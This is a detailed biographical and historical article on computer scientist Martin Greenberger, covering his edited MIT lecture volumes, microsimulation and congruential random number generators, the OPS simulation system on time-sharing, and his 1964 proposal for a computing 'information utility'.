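# Martin Greenberger: computer simulation, the information utility and models in public policy

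## Greenberger's career and the books he edited

Martin Greenberger, born in 1931, is an American applied mathematician and computer scientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Johns Hopkins University and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His best-known idea is the information utility, his 1964 name for an enterprise that would supply computing and information to subscribers over communication lines, much as power companies supply electricity. He also studied computer simulation of the economy and, later, the use of computer models in government. He edited books in which other contributors, including several more famous than he was, argued about what computers were for.

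### Some terms

In the 1950s most computers worked by batch processing. A programmer handed in a deck of punched cards, operators ran the submitted programs one after another, and the programmer came back later for the printout, with no access to the machine during the run. One mistyped card could mean another trip. This kept a very expensive machine busy but did much less to keep programmers busy. Greenberger (1965), in *The Two Sides of Time Sharing*, compared the situation to a tool counter in a factory, where the clerk wants to keep the whole queue moving but a mechanic with a costly machine standing idle wants his wrench immediately. Operations managers and programmers had the same conflict in computer centres, and Greenberger thought it was the main reason people developed time-sharing.

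Time-sharing divides a computer's time among many users at terminals so quickly that each seems to have the machine alone. A supervisory program goes round the terminals and gives each a short slice of processing. People at terminals spend most of their time reading, typing and thinking, so few of them need the processor at any one moment. If thirty people all wanted work done at once, each would get a thirtieth of the machine. The supervisor also has to keep one user's faulty program from damaging another's, manage everyone's files, and let batch jobs run in the background.

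Project MAC was an MIT research programme that developed and used time-sharing. It began in 1963 with US Defense Department money. MAC stood for both "Multi-Access Computer", the equipment, and "Machine-Aided Cognition", what users hoped to get from it. In 1965, by Greenberger's account, the equipment had priority, but his own group worked mostly on machine-aided cognition, building the OPS system for calculation, data analysis and simulation.

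Simulation means running a computer model of a system step by step to see how it would behave under chosen conditions. Greenberger used the example of estimating how long a one-second request would have to wait on a time-sharing computer with fifty terminals. The manager could experiment on the real users, but they would complain. An analyst could instead write a program containing fifty imaginary users, let their requests arrive at random, advance the clock and record the waits. This method gives an answer quickly, but the answer is only as accurate as the analyst's guess about how often real people send requests.

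### From Harvard to UCLA

Greenberger took his doctorate at Harvard in 1958 with a thesis on simulating the US economy on a computer. His advisers were Howard Aiken, who had conceived the Harvard Mark I, one of the first large automatic calculators, and Philippe Le Corbeiller, a specialist in the theory of oscillations who had urged economists in the 1930s to use it to explain business cycles.

He had started working with computers well before that. When The Atlantic published his *The Computers of Tomorrow* in May 1964, it said he had been working with them for fourteen years, so he began around 1950, when he was still in his teens. Accounts of his career also mention early work at IBM, but the dates and his job title are undocumented.

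In 1964 The Atlantic listed Greenberger as an associate professor at MIT's School of Industrial Management, soon afterwards renamed the Alfred P. Sloan School of Management. His 1965 paper lists two affiliations, the Sloan School and Project MAC. He was still publishing from MIT in 1966, when *Computer in the organization* appeared as a Sloan working paper. The date of his first appointment is less certain, but he had probably arrived by spring 1961, because he edited the School's lectures from that spring.

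Greenberger's career is less well documented after 1966. He went to Johns Hopkins, worked on energy at the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by American electricity companies, and later joined UCLA, but firm dates and titles for these three posts are lacking. The Johns Hopkins Press published his 1971 book. This is consistent with a move to Baltimore in the late 1960s but does not prove it, since university presses often publish authors from elsewhere.

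### The MIT lectures of 1961

MIT turned one hundred in 1961 and celebrated in style. Smith, in *Macmillan, Rusk Stress Unity In MIT Centennial Addresses*, reported a week of speeches and international conferences for The Harvard Crimson, with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, among the speakers. The School of Industrial Management made its own contribution, a series of eight lectures on "Management and the Computer of the Future", with a grant from IBM. Each evening had a speaker, a chairman and two discussants. The magazine Computers and Automation (1961) printed the programme that April:

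| Date | Speaker | Announced title | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Alan Perlis | Computers in the Educational Process | Peter Elias, J. C. R. Licklider |
| 13 March | Jay Forrester | Managerial Decision Making as a Feedback System | Charles Holt, Ronald Howard |
| 22 March | Herbert Simon | Computer Simulation of Human Thinking and Problem Solving | George Miller, Marvin Minsky |
| 27 March | John Kemeny | A Library for 2000 A.D. | Robert Fano, Gilbert King |
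| 5 May | C. P. Snow | Scientists and Decision Making | Elting Morison, Norbert Wiener |
| 8 May | George Brown | The Changing Structure of Computer Programs for Describing Complex Processes | Michael Barnett, Grace Hopper |
| 16 May | Nicholas Metropolis | Trends in Computer Design | Gene Amdahl, John McCarthy |
| 22 May | John Pierce | What Computers Can Do Better | Walter Rosenblith, Claude Shannon |

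The list is unusual for a series about management, because very few of these people were managers or taught management. Shannon had founded information theory, and Hopper had written some of the first compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code. Two of the discussants, Licklider and Fano, would soon be important to Greenberger. Licklider went to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1962 and arranged the money for Project MAC, and Fano became the project's first director.

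MIT Press and the New York publisher Wiley jointly published the result as Greenberger's *Management and the Computer of the Future* (1962), a volume of 340 pages. It departs from the announced programme in at least one place, with a chapter on time-sharing by McCarthy, whom the April notice listed only as a discussant. A journal for managers of industrial research ran a piece by Charles C. Golden (1963) on the book that January, and The American Mathematical Monthly reviewed it in March.

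MIT Press reissued the book in 1965, three years after the first edition, as Greenberger's *Computers and the World of the Future*. It was still 340 pages long, but the new title dropped the word "management" and suits the contents better. The Computer History Museum, however, files its copy under business data processing, where readers looking for Snow or Wiener are unlikely to find it.

Perlis, who ran the computation center at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, opened the series by complaining about how universities taught programming. By his count they had more than 100 computers, up from fewer than 25 in 1955, and they taught programming as though the computer were just another workshop tool. Many schools thought the subject had so little intellectual content that they offered it only in short after-hours courses without credit. Perlis wanted every engineering and science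 student to start programming in the first year, and liberal arts students to start by the second.

Perlis based his argument on what programming teaches. A student who programs has to describe a process exactly, provide for cases that will almost never occur, choose a representation for the data, and show that the procedure works. Perlis also wanted students to realise that a computer can simulate, to varying degrees of approximation, a process that has nothing to do with computers. These are general habits of mind, and he thought a student who first uses a computer late, to get a particular calculation done, is unlikely to rethink a whole subject because of it.

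Perlis admitted that his evidence was thin. Carnegie had taught such a course to 46 students for one term and had just enrolled 200 freshmen. At about twenty programs each, that makes some 5,000 programs to mark in sixteen weeks, so the staff had the computer do the marking. This shows that Carnegie could run the course, but not whether it improved the students' thinking. It is also unclear what students learned from the Carnegie management game, in which they ran imaginary companies inside a computer model. Perlis reported that its creators believed it would teach forecasting, planning and working with other people. They may well have been right, but he offered no evidence beyond their belief.

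On Forrester's evening, he and Holt, one of his discussants, represented two ways of using computers in management. Forrester treated a company as a feedback system in which managers react to late information and their reactions change the company, causing orders and stocks to swing. He simulated the whole loop and looked for policies that calmed it. Holt had worked with Simon and others at Carnegie on a method that expressed the costs of hiring, overtime and inventory as equations, then solved for the production schedule with the lowest total cost. That schedule is useful if the equations describe the factory accurately. A simulation can include messier behaviour, but the policy chosen from it may not be the best one available. Greenberger returned to this trade-off repeatedly in his later work on models in government.

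### Snow, Wiener and the editor

The fifth lecture turned from business to the question of who makes decisions when most people cannot follow the reasoning behind them. Snow, who gave the lecture, was a British novelist, scientist and former civil servant. One of his two discussants was Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Each man set out his position elsewhere, Snow a few months before the MIT lecture and Wiener three years after it, and they had different worries.

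Opening his Godkin lectures at Harvard in November 1960, Snow warned that in advanced industrial societies a handful of men secretly make decisions that determine whether everyone else lives or dies. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960) lists among his examples the decision to start work on the atom bomb and the American and Russian decisions about intercontinental missiles. He discussed one case at length, the secret British decision of 1935 to develop radar, and presented it through a quarrel between two scientists, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann.

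Britain's closed decision on radar turned out very well, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that closed decisions are bad decisions. A narrower version of Snow's point still holds, because the outcome depended on which scientist the right official listened to, and a public that knew nothing about the question could not improve the chances of a good decision.

The Marginalian (2019) reprinted a passage from Wiener's 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* in which he worried about leaving decisions to an "inexorable machine". He began with the easy case, in which good and evil stand in two clear lines and everyone knows who the enemy is. He then considered people who must work out each time who is friend and who is enemy, and who have handed the decision to a machine. They must put the right questions to it in advance, without fully understanding how it will arrive at its answers.

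The two dangers call for different remedies. When a small group decides in secret, publicity helps, and so does a better scientific education for officials. Publicity helps much less with Wiener's problem, because everyone in the country could read the question the operators put to the machine and still not see that it was the wrong question until the answer had taken effect. The remedy there is the ability to stop and ask again. The two dangers can also arise together, when a few experts run a machine they only partly understand.

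None of these views is Greenberger's own, and an editor need not agree with everything he prints. In his 1965 paper on time-sharing, he declined to judge the merits of the new systems. He thought debating the good and bad of time-sharing was healthy but premature, rather like the Harvard sweatshirts that some parents put on three-year-olds. The time for that debate would come once applications had been growing for some years. His position was reasonable for a technology hardly anyone had used, but it carries a risk that Wiener would have spotted at once, which is that a system may have too many users to change by the time it can be judged properly.

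### The 1971 volume and the later books

Greenberger's *Computers, Communications, and the Public Interest* (1971) again combined talks with discussion. Its most famous chapter is Simon's "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) describes as the transcript of a talk and a panel with the political scientist Karl Deutsch and the economist Martin Shubik. Simon had lectured on the simulation of human thinking in the 1961 series, and he won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978.

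Simon began with an example about rabbits. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female, and the neighbourhood now had many rabbits and little lettuce. An abundance of one thing creates a shortage of whatever it consumes. Information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage at length, including the more useful sentence after this much-quoted line, in which Simon says that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He told his friends to work out what The New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but none of them cancelled a subscription, and Simon allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs.

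Simon argued from this that a new computer or department lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information that others used to receive than it sends out. An office passes this test if it reads 500 pages a week that managers previously read for themselves and circulates a 20-page summary. A computer that turns data nobody used to look at into a 200-page weekly report fails, however accurate the report, and the added load is ten times greater if ten managers have to read it. Simon concluded that a management information system should rearrange what reaches managers so that they spend less time receiving it, rather than aim to bring them all the information they need.

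This argument was awkward for the computer business of 1971, which was selling management information systems largely on how much information they could deliver. It is also awkward for the information utility. If attention is the scarce resource, a utility that sends subscribers ever more information adds to the demands on their attention, unless it also does some of the reading for them.

However, the test measures only volume, so a filter can pass it while discarding the one page that mattered. Whoever writes the filter's rules decides what the manager never sees, and the manager would have difficulty noticing. Snow's concern about decisions made by a handful of people also applies in this more ordinary setting.

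Simon had mixed views on how well people cope with abundant information. He thought their habits came from a time when information was scarce, when Abraham Lincoln walked miles to borrow a book, and no longer suited a world of broadcasting and Xerox machines. Most people he knew could not bring themselves to throw away a bound volume. Yet in the panel discussion he said that common sense protects people from the worst effects, and he offered his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. The rule works because it gives people time to find the flaw in the argument. Caulfield first read Simon's essay in 2015 and found it even more relevant in 2018.

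The subjects of Greenberger's later edited books changed with the technology. *Networks for Research and Education* (1974), which he edited with Julius Aronofsky, James McKenney and William Massy, considered how universities might share computers and information over a national network instead of each buying its own. *Electronic Publishing Plus* (1985) covered electronic publishing, and *On Multimedia* (1990) covered computers that combine text, sound and moving pictures. He co-wrote his books on policy and energy models, published in 1976 and 1983.

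## Simulation, from the Harvard thesis to the OPS system

Greenberger's 1958 thesis was titled "Computer Simulation of the United States Social Economy". The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Martin Greenberger* entry lists it under economics and the social sciences, although neither of his advisers was an economist. In 1961 he published *Microanalysis of Socioeconomic Systems* with Guy Orcutt, John Korbel and Alice Rivlin. The thesis very probably came out of the same project as the book. Orcutt had proposed the book's method in 1957, and Rivlin later became the first director of the Congressional Budget Office.

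Most economic models of the time related totals to other totals, such as national income to national spending. Orcutt objected that totals hide differences that matter. Suppose a government taxes income above $4,000 at 20 percent, and one household earns $2,000 while another earns $10,000. The first pays nothing and the second pays $1,200. A model that uses only the average income, $6,000, gives a tax of $400 per household, or $800 in all, which is a third too low. Microsimulation avoids this error by following many individual people or households and adding up the results.

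### Ten thousand imaginary people

The analyst starts with a sample of people, each with a record of age, sex, marital status and family. The program takes the records one at a time. For each event that could happen to a person that month, it looks up the probability for someone of that description, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and makes the event happen if the number is below the probability. It then updates the records, so a husband's death changes his wife's status to widowed and a birth adds a new record. After processing everyone, the program counts the population, scales the counts up to the whole country and starts on the next month. The part of the 1961 model that the four got running dealt mainly with births, deaths, marriages and divorces, so it was closer to a demonstration of the method than to a model of the whole economy.

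If a simulated population has 10,000 people, each with a probability of 0.001 of dying in a given month, the expected number of deaths that month is 10. The variance is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or just under 10, and its square root, about 3, is the typical chance variation. Seven deaths in one month and thirteen in the next are therefore no evidence that anything has changed. If each record stands for 18,000 Americans, roughly right for 1960, the estimate for the month is 180,000 deaths, give or take 57,000. Over a year the count is about 120, give or take 11, a much smaller relative error. Halving the relative error takes four times as many people, and computer time was expensive.

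All this assumes that the draws behave as if they were random. If low numbers tend to follow low numbers, deaths will cluster among people with adjacent records, who may well be husband and wife. The simulation could then miscount widows even if the total number of deaths was correct.

### Making random numbers

Monthly draws for 10,000 people over ten years require 1.2 million random numbers for deaths alone. L'Ecuyer (2017), in *History of Uniform Random Number Generation*, describes the available sources. The RAND Corporation used electronic pulses to make a table of a million random digits, available first on punched cards and from 1955 as a book. Split into four-digit numbers, the table would cover only 25 simulated months. Reading cards was also slow. An electronic noise source attached to the computer would never run out, but it could not produce the same sequence twice, which analysts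 need to do when hunting for a programming error or comparing two policies with the same random numbers.

In 1946 John von Neumann proposed computing each number from the last by squaring it and keeping the middle digits. With two digits, 79 squared is 6241, which gives 24. Squaring 24 gives 0576, hence 57, and squaring 57 gives 3249, hence 24 again, so the sequence repeats. With more digits, the sequence lasts longer. In 1956 Nicholas Metropolis reported a trial that produced about 500,000 numbers before it reached zero and stayed there. In the imaginary population, this would happen in month fifty, and everyone would then die because every draw would be zero, which is below 0.001.

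Greenberger (1961), in *An a priori determination of serial correlation in computer generated random numbers*, studied a newer rule, the mixed congruential method. He cites an appendix to the microanalysis book in it, so the mathematics and the social model belonged together. The rule is

x(n+1) = a x(n) + c, modulo m

where "modulo m" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by m. Dividing each x by m then gives a number between 0 and 1. With m = 100, a = 21, c = 1 and a start at 0, the sequence runs 1, 22, 63, 24, 5 and so on, and goes through all hundred possible values before it repeats. A real generator uses a far larger m, usually one that fits the computer's word length.

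Greenberger wanted to know how strongly each value is correlated with the next, and to know it before generating any numbers. R. R. Coveyou had already published an estimate for the full cycle:

(1/a) × [1 − 6(c/m)(1 − c/m)]

Greenberger proved that the true correlation differs from this by no more than about a/m. If c is small, the correlation is at most about 1/a + a/m. Raising the multiplier a shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the sum is smallest when a is the square root of m. For m = 10^10, that means a multiplier near 100,000 and a correlation of at most 0.00002, which is negligible for any social model.

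It is a neat result, and it was easy to read too much into it. Allard, Dobell and Hull (1963), in *Mixed Congruential Random Number Generators for Decimal Machines*, tested more than a thousand multipliers with m = 10^10. For each they took 100 blocks of 1,000 numbers and checked whether the numbers spread evenly over ten intervals, and whether successive pairs spread evenly over a ten-by-ten grid. They boiled each test down to one score, which should exceed 21.7 only about once in a hundred times. Three of their multipliers, all with c = 1 and a start at 0, show the difficulty:

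| Multiplier | Full-cycle correlation from Greenberger's formula | Frequency score | Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | about 0.0099 | 20.6 | 3.8 |
| 100,001 | at most about 0.00002 | 520.8 | 900.0 |
| 100,021 | at most about 0.00002 | 4.4 | 14.8 |

Under the square-root rule, the second and third multipliers are equally good and the first is about five hundred times worse. In the tests, the second performed very badly, and more complicated values of c improved it but never made it acceptable. The first, 101, went on to pass many further trials. It was also very fast, because a decimal machine can multiply a number by 101 by shifting its digits two places and adding the original number.

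Allard and colleagues explained that the theoretical estimate covers the full cycle, here ten billion numbers, and need not apply to the much shorter stretches that people use. Their algebra makes it possible to see exactly what goes wrong. With a = 100,001 and a start at 0, the nth value is

x(n) = n + 100,000 × n(n − 1)/2, modulo 10^10

so the first few draws, after dividing by m, are approximately 0, 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.0001. The sequence climbs without a single step down until draw 447, which is about 0.997. In the imaginary population the first fourteen people on the list all die in the first month, and then more than four hundred in a row survive.

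The correlation over the whole cycle is still tiny, because the step from one draw to the next grows by 0.00001 each time. When the step is near zero, neighbouring draws are almost equal and the correlation is strongly positive. About 50,000 draws later, the step is near one half, high draws alternate with low ones, and the correlation is negative. These positive and negative correlations cancel when averaged over every step size. Greenberger's theorem was correct, but a simulation of one month is affected by the local correlation rather than the average.

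He returned to the subject in March 1965 with a short article, "Method in Randomness". Even a generator whose pairs are good over short stretches can have a serious fault, because a simulation often uses three draws in succession on one person or one family. A multiplier of 2^18 + 3, with c = 0 and m = 2^35, shows how this happens. It suits a machine with 35-bit numbers, and it is close enough to the square root of m for successive values to have almost no correlation. But two steps of the rule multiply x(n) by the square of a, and

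(2^18 + 3)^2 = 2^36 + 6 × 2^18 + 9 = 2^36 + 6(2^18 + 3) − 9

Since 2^36 is a multiple of 2^35, it leaves no remainder and drops out. Because (2^18 + 3) x(n) is just x(n+1), what remains is

x(n+2) = 6x(n+1) − 9x(n), modulo 2^35

Any two draws therefore fix the third by simple arithmetic. Plotted as points in a cube, all the triples lie on just fifteen parallel planes. Suppose two people in a row have died, so that both draws were below 0.001. The third draw must then be below 0.006 or above 0.991, and the next person's chance of dying is about one in ten instead of one in a thousand. Two deaths in a row are rare enough that this would hardly change a count of deaths, but a model that used three successive draws to place a family on a map or choose its income, age and size would have whole regions with no families. IBM's widely used generator RANDU had the same fault, with 2^16 + 3 and 2^31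 in place of the larger numbers. George Marsaglia proved in 1968 that every generator of this kind puts its points on planes, though a well-chosen multiplier gives so many planes that most users can ignore them.

### OPS-1 and the spring seminar

A bad random number generator spoils a finished model, and Greenberger was also unhappy with how models were developed. Analysts normally designed a model on paper and wrote the program before they used the computer. In *A New Methodology for Computer Simulation*, Greenberger (1964) argued that this was too late, and that researchers would gain a good deal from having the machine available during the earlier, creative stages.

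He had tried this out that spring with a graduate seminar of eleven students at the Sloan School, using MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS). Greenberger (1964) reported in May, in *The OPS-1 Manual*, that several of them had never used CTSS before but were using it successfully within a week. At the second meeting he sketched a system. He paired novices with experienced students and told each team to program one or two general-purpose "operators", subroutines that a user could combine. A few came back the next week with finished programs, but most brought questions and suggestions for improvements.

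The seminar lasted only one term, and the argument over design could have taken up much of it. Greenberger had a subgroup settle the specifications, because he thought people would answer design questions better after using a system than before. The rest of the seminar accepted them, and OPS-1 was working by March 18.

OPS had a simple design. All the operators worked on one common body of data in the computer's memory and did not call each other directly, so a student could add or replace one without disrupting the rest. Users could run an operator as soon as they had entered it, so they could test a half-built model. The system prompted beginners at length and let experienced users reduce the prompting. The students then used it for their own projects, including an automated stock exchange, a project scheduler, an accounting and budgeting system, and a simulation of the floor of a savings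 bank. Robert Welsh turned OPS into a simulation system called OPSIM.

### What OPS-3 could do

OPS-1 identified its operators by number. The one for modifying data, for example, was OP 15. In OPS-3, which followed in 1965, users called operators by name. Typing FIT Y TO X1 X2 X3 ran a regression, which calculated how far three measured quantities accounted for a fourth. SET did arithmetic on whole tables of numbers at once, and DRAW supplied a random number from a chosen distribution. Users could string operators together into a compound operator, name it, and then use it like any other. They could also run the pieces while putting them together, without first translating the whole program into machine code.

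The important part for simulation was AGENDA, a list of future events that the user could inspect and change at any time. In a simulation of a hospital reception desk, for example, which Project MAC lists in its progress report to July 1965, a compound operator for one patient would draw the time until the next patient arrives and put that arrival on the agenda. WAIT, which holds an activity until some condition is true, would then hold the patient until the desk was free. DELAY would hold the patient again for the length of the interview, and then the patient would leave. If the queue grew absurdly long, the analyst could stop the run, find from the agenda that he had entered the arrival rate wrongly, correct it and carry on. Greenberger's group also simulated an inventory system, a queue with several servers, and a stock exchange where a person at a terminal could place orders alongside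 the simulated traders.

### The two sides of the counter

Most of the effort in time-sharing was going into the supervisory programs. In his 1965 paper on time-sharing, Greenberger called this the system's side and contrasted it with the user's side, where he put OPS. He made a comparison with a tool counter, taken from Georges Brigham's study of an aircraft factory. The clerk's problem and the mechanic's problem differ mathematically only in what each man wants. A clerk who serves small orders first brings down the average wait, but this doesn't help a mechanic with a long order. If a one-minute order and a ten-minute order arrive together, serving the long one first makes the waits 0 and 10 minutes, and serving the short one first makes them 0 and 1.

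His main example was the problem of how long users wait when a processor serves N terminals in turn for one second each. He posed it for every N from 1 to 50, and also asked how much time would be left over for batch jobs. The longest wait is easy to work out, since with 50 terminals a user may have 49 people ahead in the queue. The average wait depends on how often people make requests.

Suppose each user thinks for thirty seconds between requests, and each request takes one second to process. Ten users then make at most ten requests every 31 seconds, which leaves the processor at least two-thirds of its time for batch work. With fifty users, the processor is almost never idle. It completes one request a second, so each user gets a request done about every fifty seconds, after thirty seconds of thinking, nineteen of waiting and one of processing. With around thirty users, this arithmetic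 can't predict the wait. Evenly spaced requests would cause hardly any waiting, but requests come in bunches, and the wait depends on how they bunch.

Greenberger considered three ways of getting the answer. The system could collect statistics on itself, but only for the number of terminals connected at the time. A simulation could try any number of terminals, N. A mathematical model was more elegant still. With suitable simplifying assumptions, the problem became a set of equations that a short program could solve for each N.

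Greenberger wanted to use measurement, simulation and equations together, "a little of all three, back and forth". Unless somebody measures the thirty seconds of thinking in the example, both the simulation and the equations rest on a guess. A researcher can use the simulation to check whether the simplifying assumptions do any harm, and the equations to find mistakes in the simulation, since the two should agree wherever the assumptions hold. This could take weeks or months under batch processing, but Greenberger hoped that with OPS an able researcher could do it all in "one interesting afternoon at his terminal".

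There is some evidence that he was right about the time. Elizabeth Campbell, a programmer with MIT's School of Science, told Project MAC that she and an inexperienced colleague had tried three new methods for one calculation in a single afternoon, where batch processing would have taken two or three days. She thought another job would have taken a third to a half as long on time-sharing. She also saw that such comparisons are unreliable, because people who face a long wait for each run write safer programs and keep several going at once, while people at a terminal concentrate on one and take more chances. Her figures were also one programmer's estimates, and neither job used OPS.

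It is harder to say whether OPS led to better models. The manual and the progress report list what people built with it, but they do not compare the simulated hospital desk or savings bank with a real one. Easy changes also mean that an analyst can keep adjusting a model until it gives the answer he expected. If he alters the agenda in the middle of a run, nobody can repeat the run unless he wrote down what he did, whereas batch processing at least left a deck of punched cards as a record.

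OPS also depended on CTSS, a system that few places outside MIT had, and its designers expected users to take their finished programs out of OPS-3 and run them independently. Greenberger and his colleagues Malcolm Jones, James Morris and David Ness described the system in an MIT Press book, *On-line Computation and Simulation* (1965). The OPS-3 entry in HOPL, an online encyclopedia of programming languages, calls OPS-3 the production version and lists a successor, OPS-4. Neither became a standard tool like GPSS and SIMSCRIPT, the two simulation languages that Greenberger's group had used before designing its own. The way of working did become standard, and an analyst today can fit a regression, run a simulation and plot the result in one window, though mostly with software that isn't descended from OPS.

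## Computing as a public utility

In The Atlantic in May 1964, Greenberger asked what would happen if companies sold time-sharing to everybody. The information utility he described would own large computers and the programs to run them. Subscribers in homes, offices, classrooms and factories would pay according to how much they used it and what they used it for. The utility would also gather information about their transactions and could sell that information.

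John McCarthy, who had invented the programming language Lisp and pressed MIT to adopt time-sharing, had compared computing to the telephone system three years earlier, in the lecture series that Greenberger edited. If time-sharing caught on, he said, computing might one day become a public utility too, and a large new industry could grow up around it. He imagined companies whose subscribers connected by telephone and paid only for the capacity they used. Some subscribers would sell services to the others.

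Greenberger did not mention McCarthy in The Atlantic, although he certainly knew the idea. His own contribution was mostly economic. He asked whether the state should regulate the new industry, considered how it might affect banks, insurers and stock exchanges, and treated the records the industry gathered as a second product. Others at MIT kept the narrower name "computer utility". In *The Computer Utility and the Community*, Fano (1967) discussed electric drills and vacuum cleaners, which had added to the power and precision of people's muscles, before turning to time-sharing. By then the idea had also reached the general public. Time reported that Project MAC had some 400 users and that computers would eventually be as close to everyday life as the telephone.

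### The comparison with electricity

Greenberger's first premise was that computing is about as general-purpose as electricity. Electricity runs machinery, carries messages and produces light and heat. A computer can do arithmetic, edit text, control instruments, play games and store records. A supplier of either can therefore sell to almost anyone without knowing how the customer will use it.

He then compared prices. Three cents kept a large light bulb burning all night, or bought about 30,000 additions on a large computer, leaving out overhead, communication and programming. Electricity rates had been flat for more than twenty years, while the price of computing kept falling. (It has fallen a good deal further. A processor that does three billion additions a second gets through 30,000 of them in ten microseconds.)

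The remaining difficulty was selling computing in small amounts. An electricity company can sell one watt-hour as easily as a thousand, but a computer was a single, very expensive unit. Time-sharing could divide its capacity among many users, but experiments of the day showed that supervising them and moving their programs in and out of memory could multiply the cost several times. Greenberger expected new machines designed for time-sharing to solve most of this problem. Long jobs also waited too long at busy times. He attributed this largely to free use and thought charging for the service would help.

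Of Greenberger's arguments, only the one about time-sharing gives anyone a reason to buy computing from a central supplier instead of owning a machine, and falling prices weaken it. Sharing a computer that costs millions keeps it from sitting idle, but owners can afford to leave a very cheap one unused, which is why no utility was ever formed to share pocket calculators. Greenberger was right that prices were falling but did not follow the trend far enough to see that it undermined his conclusion.

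Greenberger saw three other weaknesses in the comparison with electricity. People could get electricity by flipping a switch, whereas computers in 1964 were forbidding and usually somewhere else. Electrical appliances also each had a built-in function, while a general-purpose computer did nearly everything itself and used its terminals for little more than input and output. Greenberger expected special-purpose terminals to narrow this gap, and noted that most electrical appliances had arrived well after the power lines. Cash machines and card readers in shops later fitted his description well.

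The last weakness of the comparison with electricity was that electricity flows one way and is the same for everyone, while computing is an exchange that the user steers. For this reason, Greenberger was unsure what form computing utilities would take. This difference also affects how much power the utilities have over their customers. A computing company holds its customers' letters and accounts, while an electricity company of the 1960s knew how much current a house used but very little about what for. A firm that changes its computing supplier also has to move its data and may have to rewrite its programs, whereas a household can keep its lamps when it changes its electricity supplier.

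### Monopoly or competition

Greenberger thought the most important question might be whether information utilities should be regulated monopolies, like most American electricity companies, or private competitors. His first argument for monopoly was that nobody can store computation, so a supplier has to buy enough equipment for the busiest hour and pay for it all day.

Suppose a machine costs $2,400 a day and can do 100 jobs an hour. At full capacity, it does 2,400 jobs a day at $1 each. If customers want 100 jobs an hour for two busy hours and 20 an hour the rest of the day, it does only 640, and the supplier must charge $3.75 for each to cover the cost. If a second group of customers has the same habits but different busy hours, the supplier needs only a fifth more capacity to serve both groups. If capacity costs the same per job, the price can fall to $2.25. This favours a large supplier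 with a varied set of customers.

Another standard argument for monopoly is that rival companies would run duplicate wires down the same street. Greenberger thought this argument mostly failed for computer utilities, because they could use existing communication lines. He was more worried about duplicated programs. Each utility would have to write and maintain an enormous core system, which might be useless on any other make of machine, and too many firms writing their own would waste a great deal of effort. He thought this might decide the question in favour of a regulated monopoly.

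In favor of competition, Greenberger cited its effect on imagination and hard work, which he called "vital prerequisites" for building the utility. He gave this argument one sentence and did not take a side.

His own experience was a better argument for competition than that sentence. He had concluded from OPS-1 that people answer design questions better after using a system than before. A monopoly set up in 1964 would have had to answer most of those questions for the whole country before its system was in use. Customers find out which design works partly through what looks like duplicated effort. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated the American telephone companies, opened an inquiry into computing in 1966 and decided in 1971 to leave data processing unregulated. Commercial time-sharing companies competed for customers throughout the 1970s.

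### Personalized insurance

Insurers in 1964 sold a small number of fixed plans and put different kinds of customers into the same premium class. Greenberger proposed to hold all the statistics in a central computer and calculate a premium for each person. He expected the less risky half of customers to get better rates and switch from competitors with fixed plans, which would let the personalized insurer cut its rates again. At least one large insurer, Equitable Life, was moving in this direction. It reportedly planned to spend about $12 million over five years on 114 typewriter terminals linked to a computer at its head office.

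In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 1,000 low-risk customers with expected claims of $100 a year each, and 1,000 high-risk customers with expected claims of $300. It can't tell them apart, so, leaving aside expenses and profit, it charges everyone $200. A competitor with better statistics then offers the low-risk customers coverage for $100, and they start to leave.

| Low-risk customers still in the pool | Premium the pool needs to break even |
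|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 |
| 500 | $233 |
| 250 | $260 |
| 0 | $300 |

Each price rise gives the remaining low-risk customers a stronger reason to leave. In the end, all the low-risk customers pay $100 and the high-risk customers pay $300. Total claims are still $400,000, so the better statistics haven't saved customers money overall. They have shifted $100 a year from each high-risk customer to a low-risk one.

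People in each group still share some risk, since nobody knows whose house will burn down this year, but they no longer share the risk of being in the expensive group. Someone who doesn't yet know his group would pay $200 under pooling, but under individual pricing he has an even chance of paying $100 or $300. The average is the same, but insurance exists because people dislike that kind of gamble. If statistics could predict claims perfectly, each premium would equal that person's claims, and insurance would no longer spread any risk.

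Greenberger presented all this as an advantage, which it is for the insurer that moves first and for the low-risk half. It is easier to defend where people can change their own risk, because lower premiums for careful driving give drivers a reason to take care. That defence is weak for inherited illness. Legislators and judges have since made similar distinctions. American health insurers have been unable to charge individuals more for being ill on new policies since 2014, and European insurers have had to ignore sex in setting new premiums since the end of 2012. Such rules are harder to sustain when healthy people can decline to buy insurance, so governments often add subsidies or a duty to insure.

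### Money, markets and the sale of data

Greenberger also wanted a central exchange for credit. Every shop would have a simple terminal, and customers would carry a card, already called a "money key" by some. The shopkeeper would insert the card and key in the price, and the exchange would check the balance, record the sale and update the account. Wages and dividends would also arrive through the exchange. He expected cash and cheques almost to disappear and thieves to lose their livelihood, though he allowed that some might turn to embezzlement. He thought the computer could check itself for such fraud "without danger of corruption", but the people who write and run its programs might still take bribes.

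He described paying by card very accurately, but his plan for the stock market went further than what happened. A utility would take orders directly from investors, keep the order book, make the market and collect commission, replacing the specialists on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange and perhaps the brokers. He recognised that a design error could cost millions and that nobody could experiment on the real exchange, so he wanted to simulate each version first. His estimate of the possible loss was too low, as faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012.

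Greenberger then proposed connecting the two systems, so that the exchange would check a buyer's credit before each trade and stop excessive borrowing. He admitted that this might sound "more than a bit Orwellian" but thought the potential for good was enormous. He partly blamed loose credit for the share price falls of 1929 and May 1962, and suggested that central control could bring the United States "within an arm's length" of stabilizing its economy.

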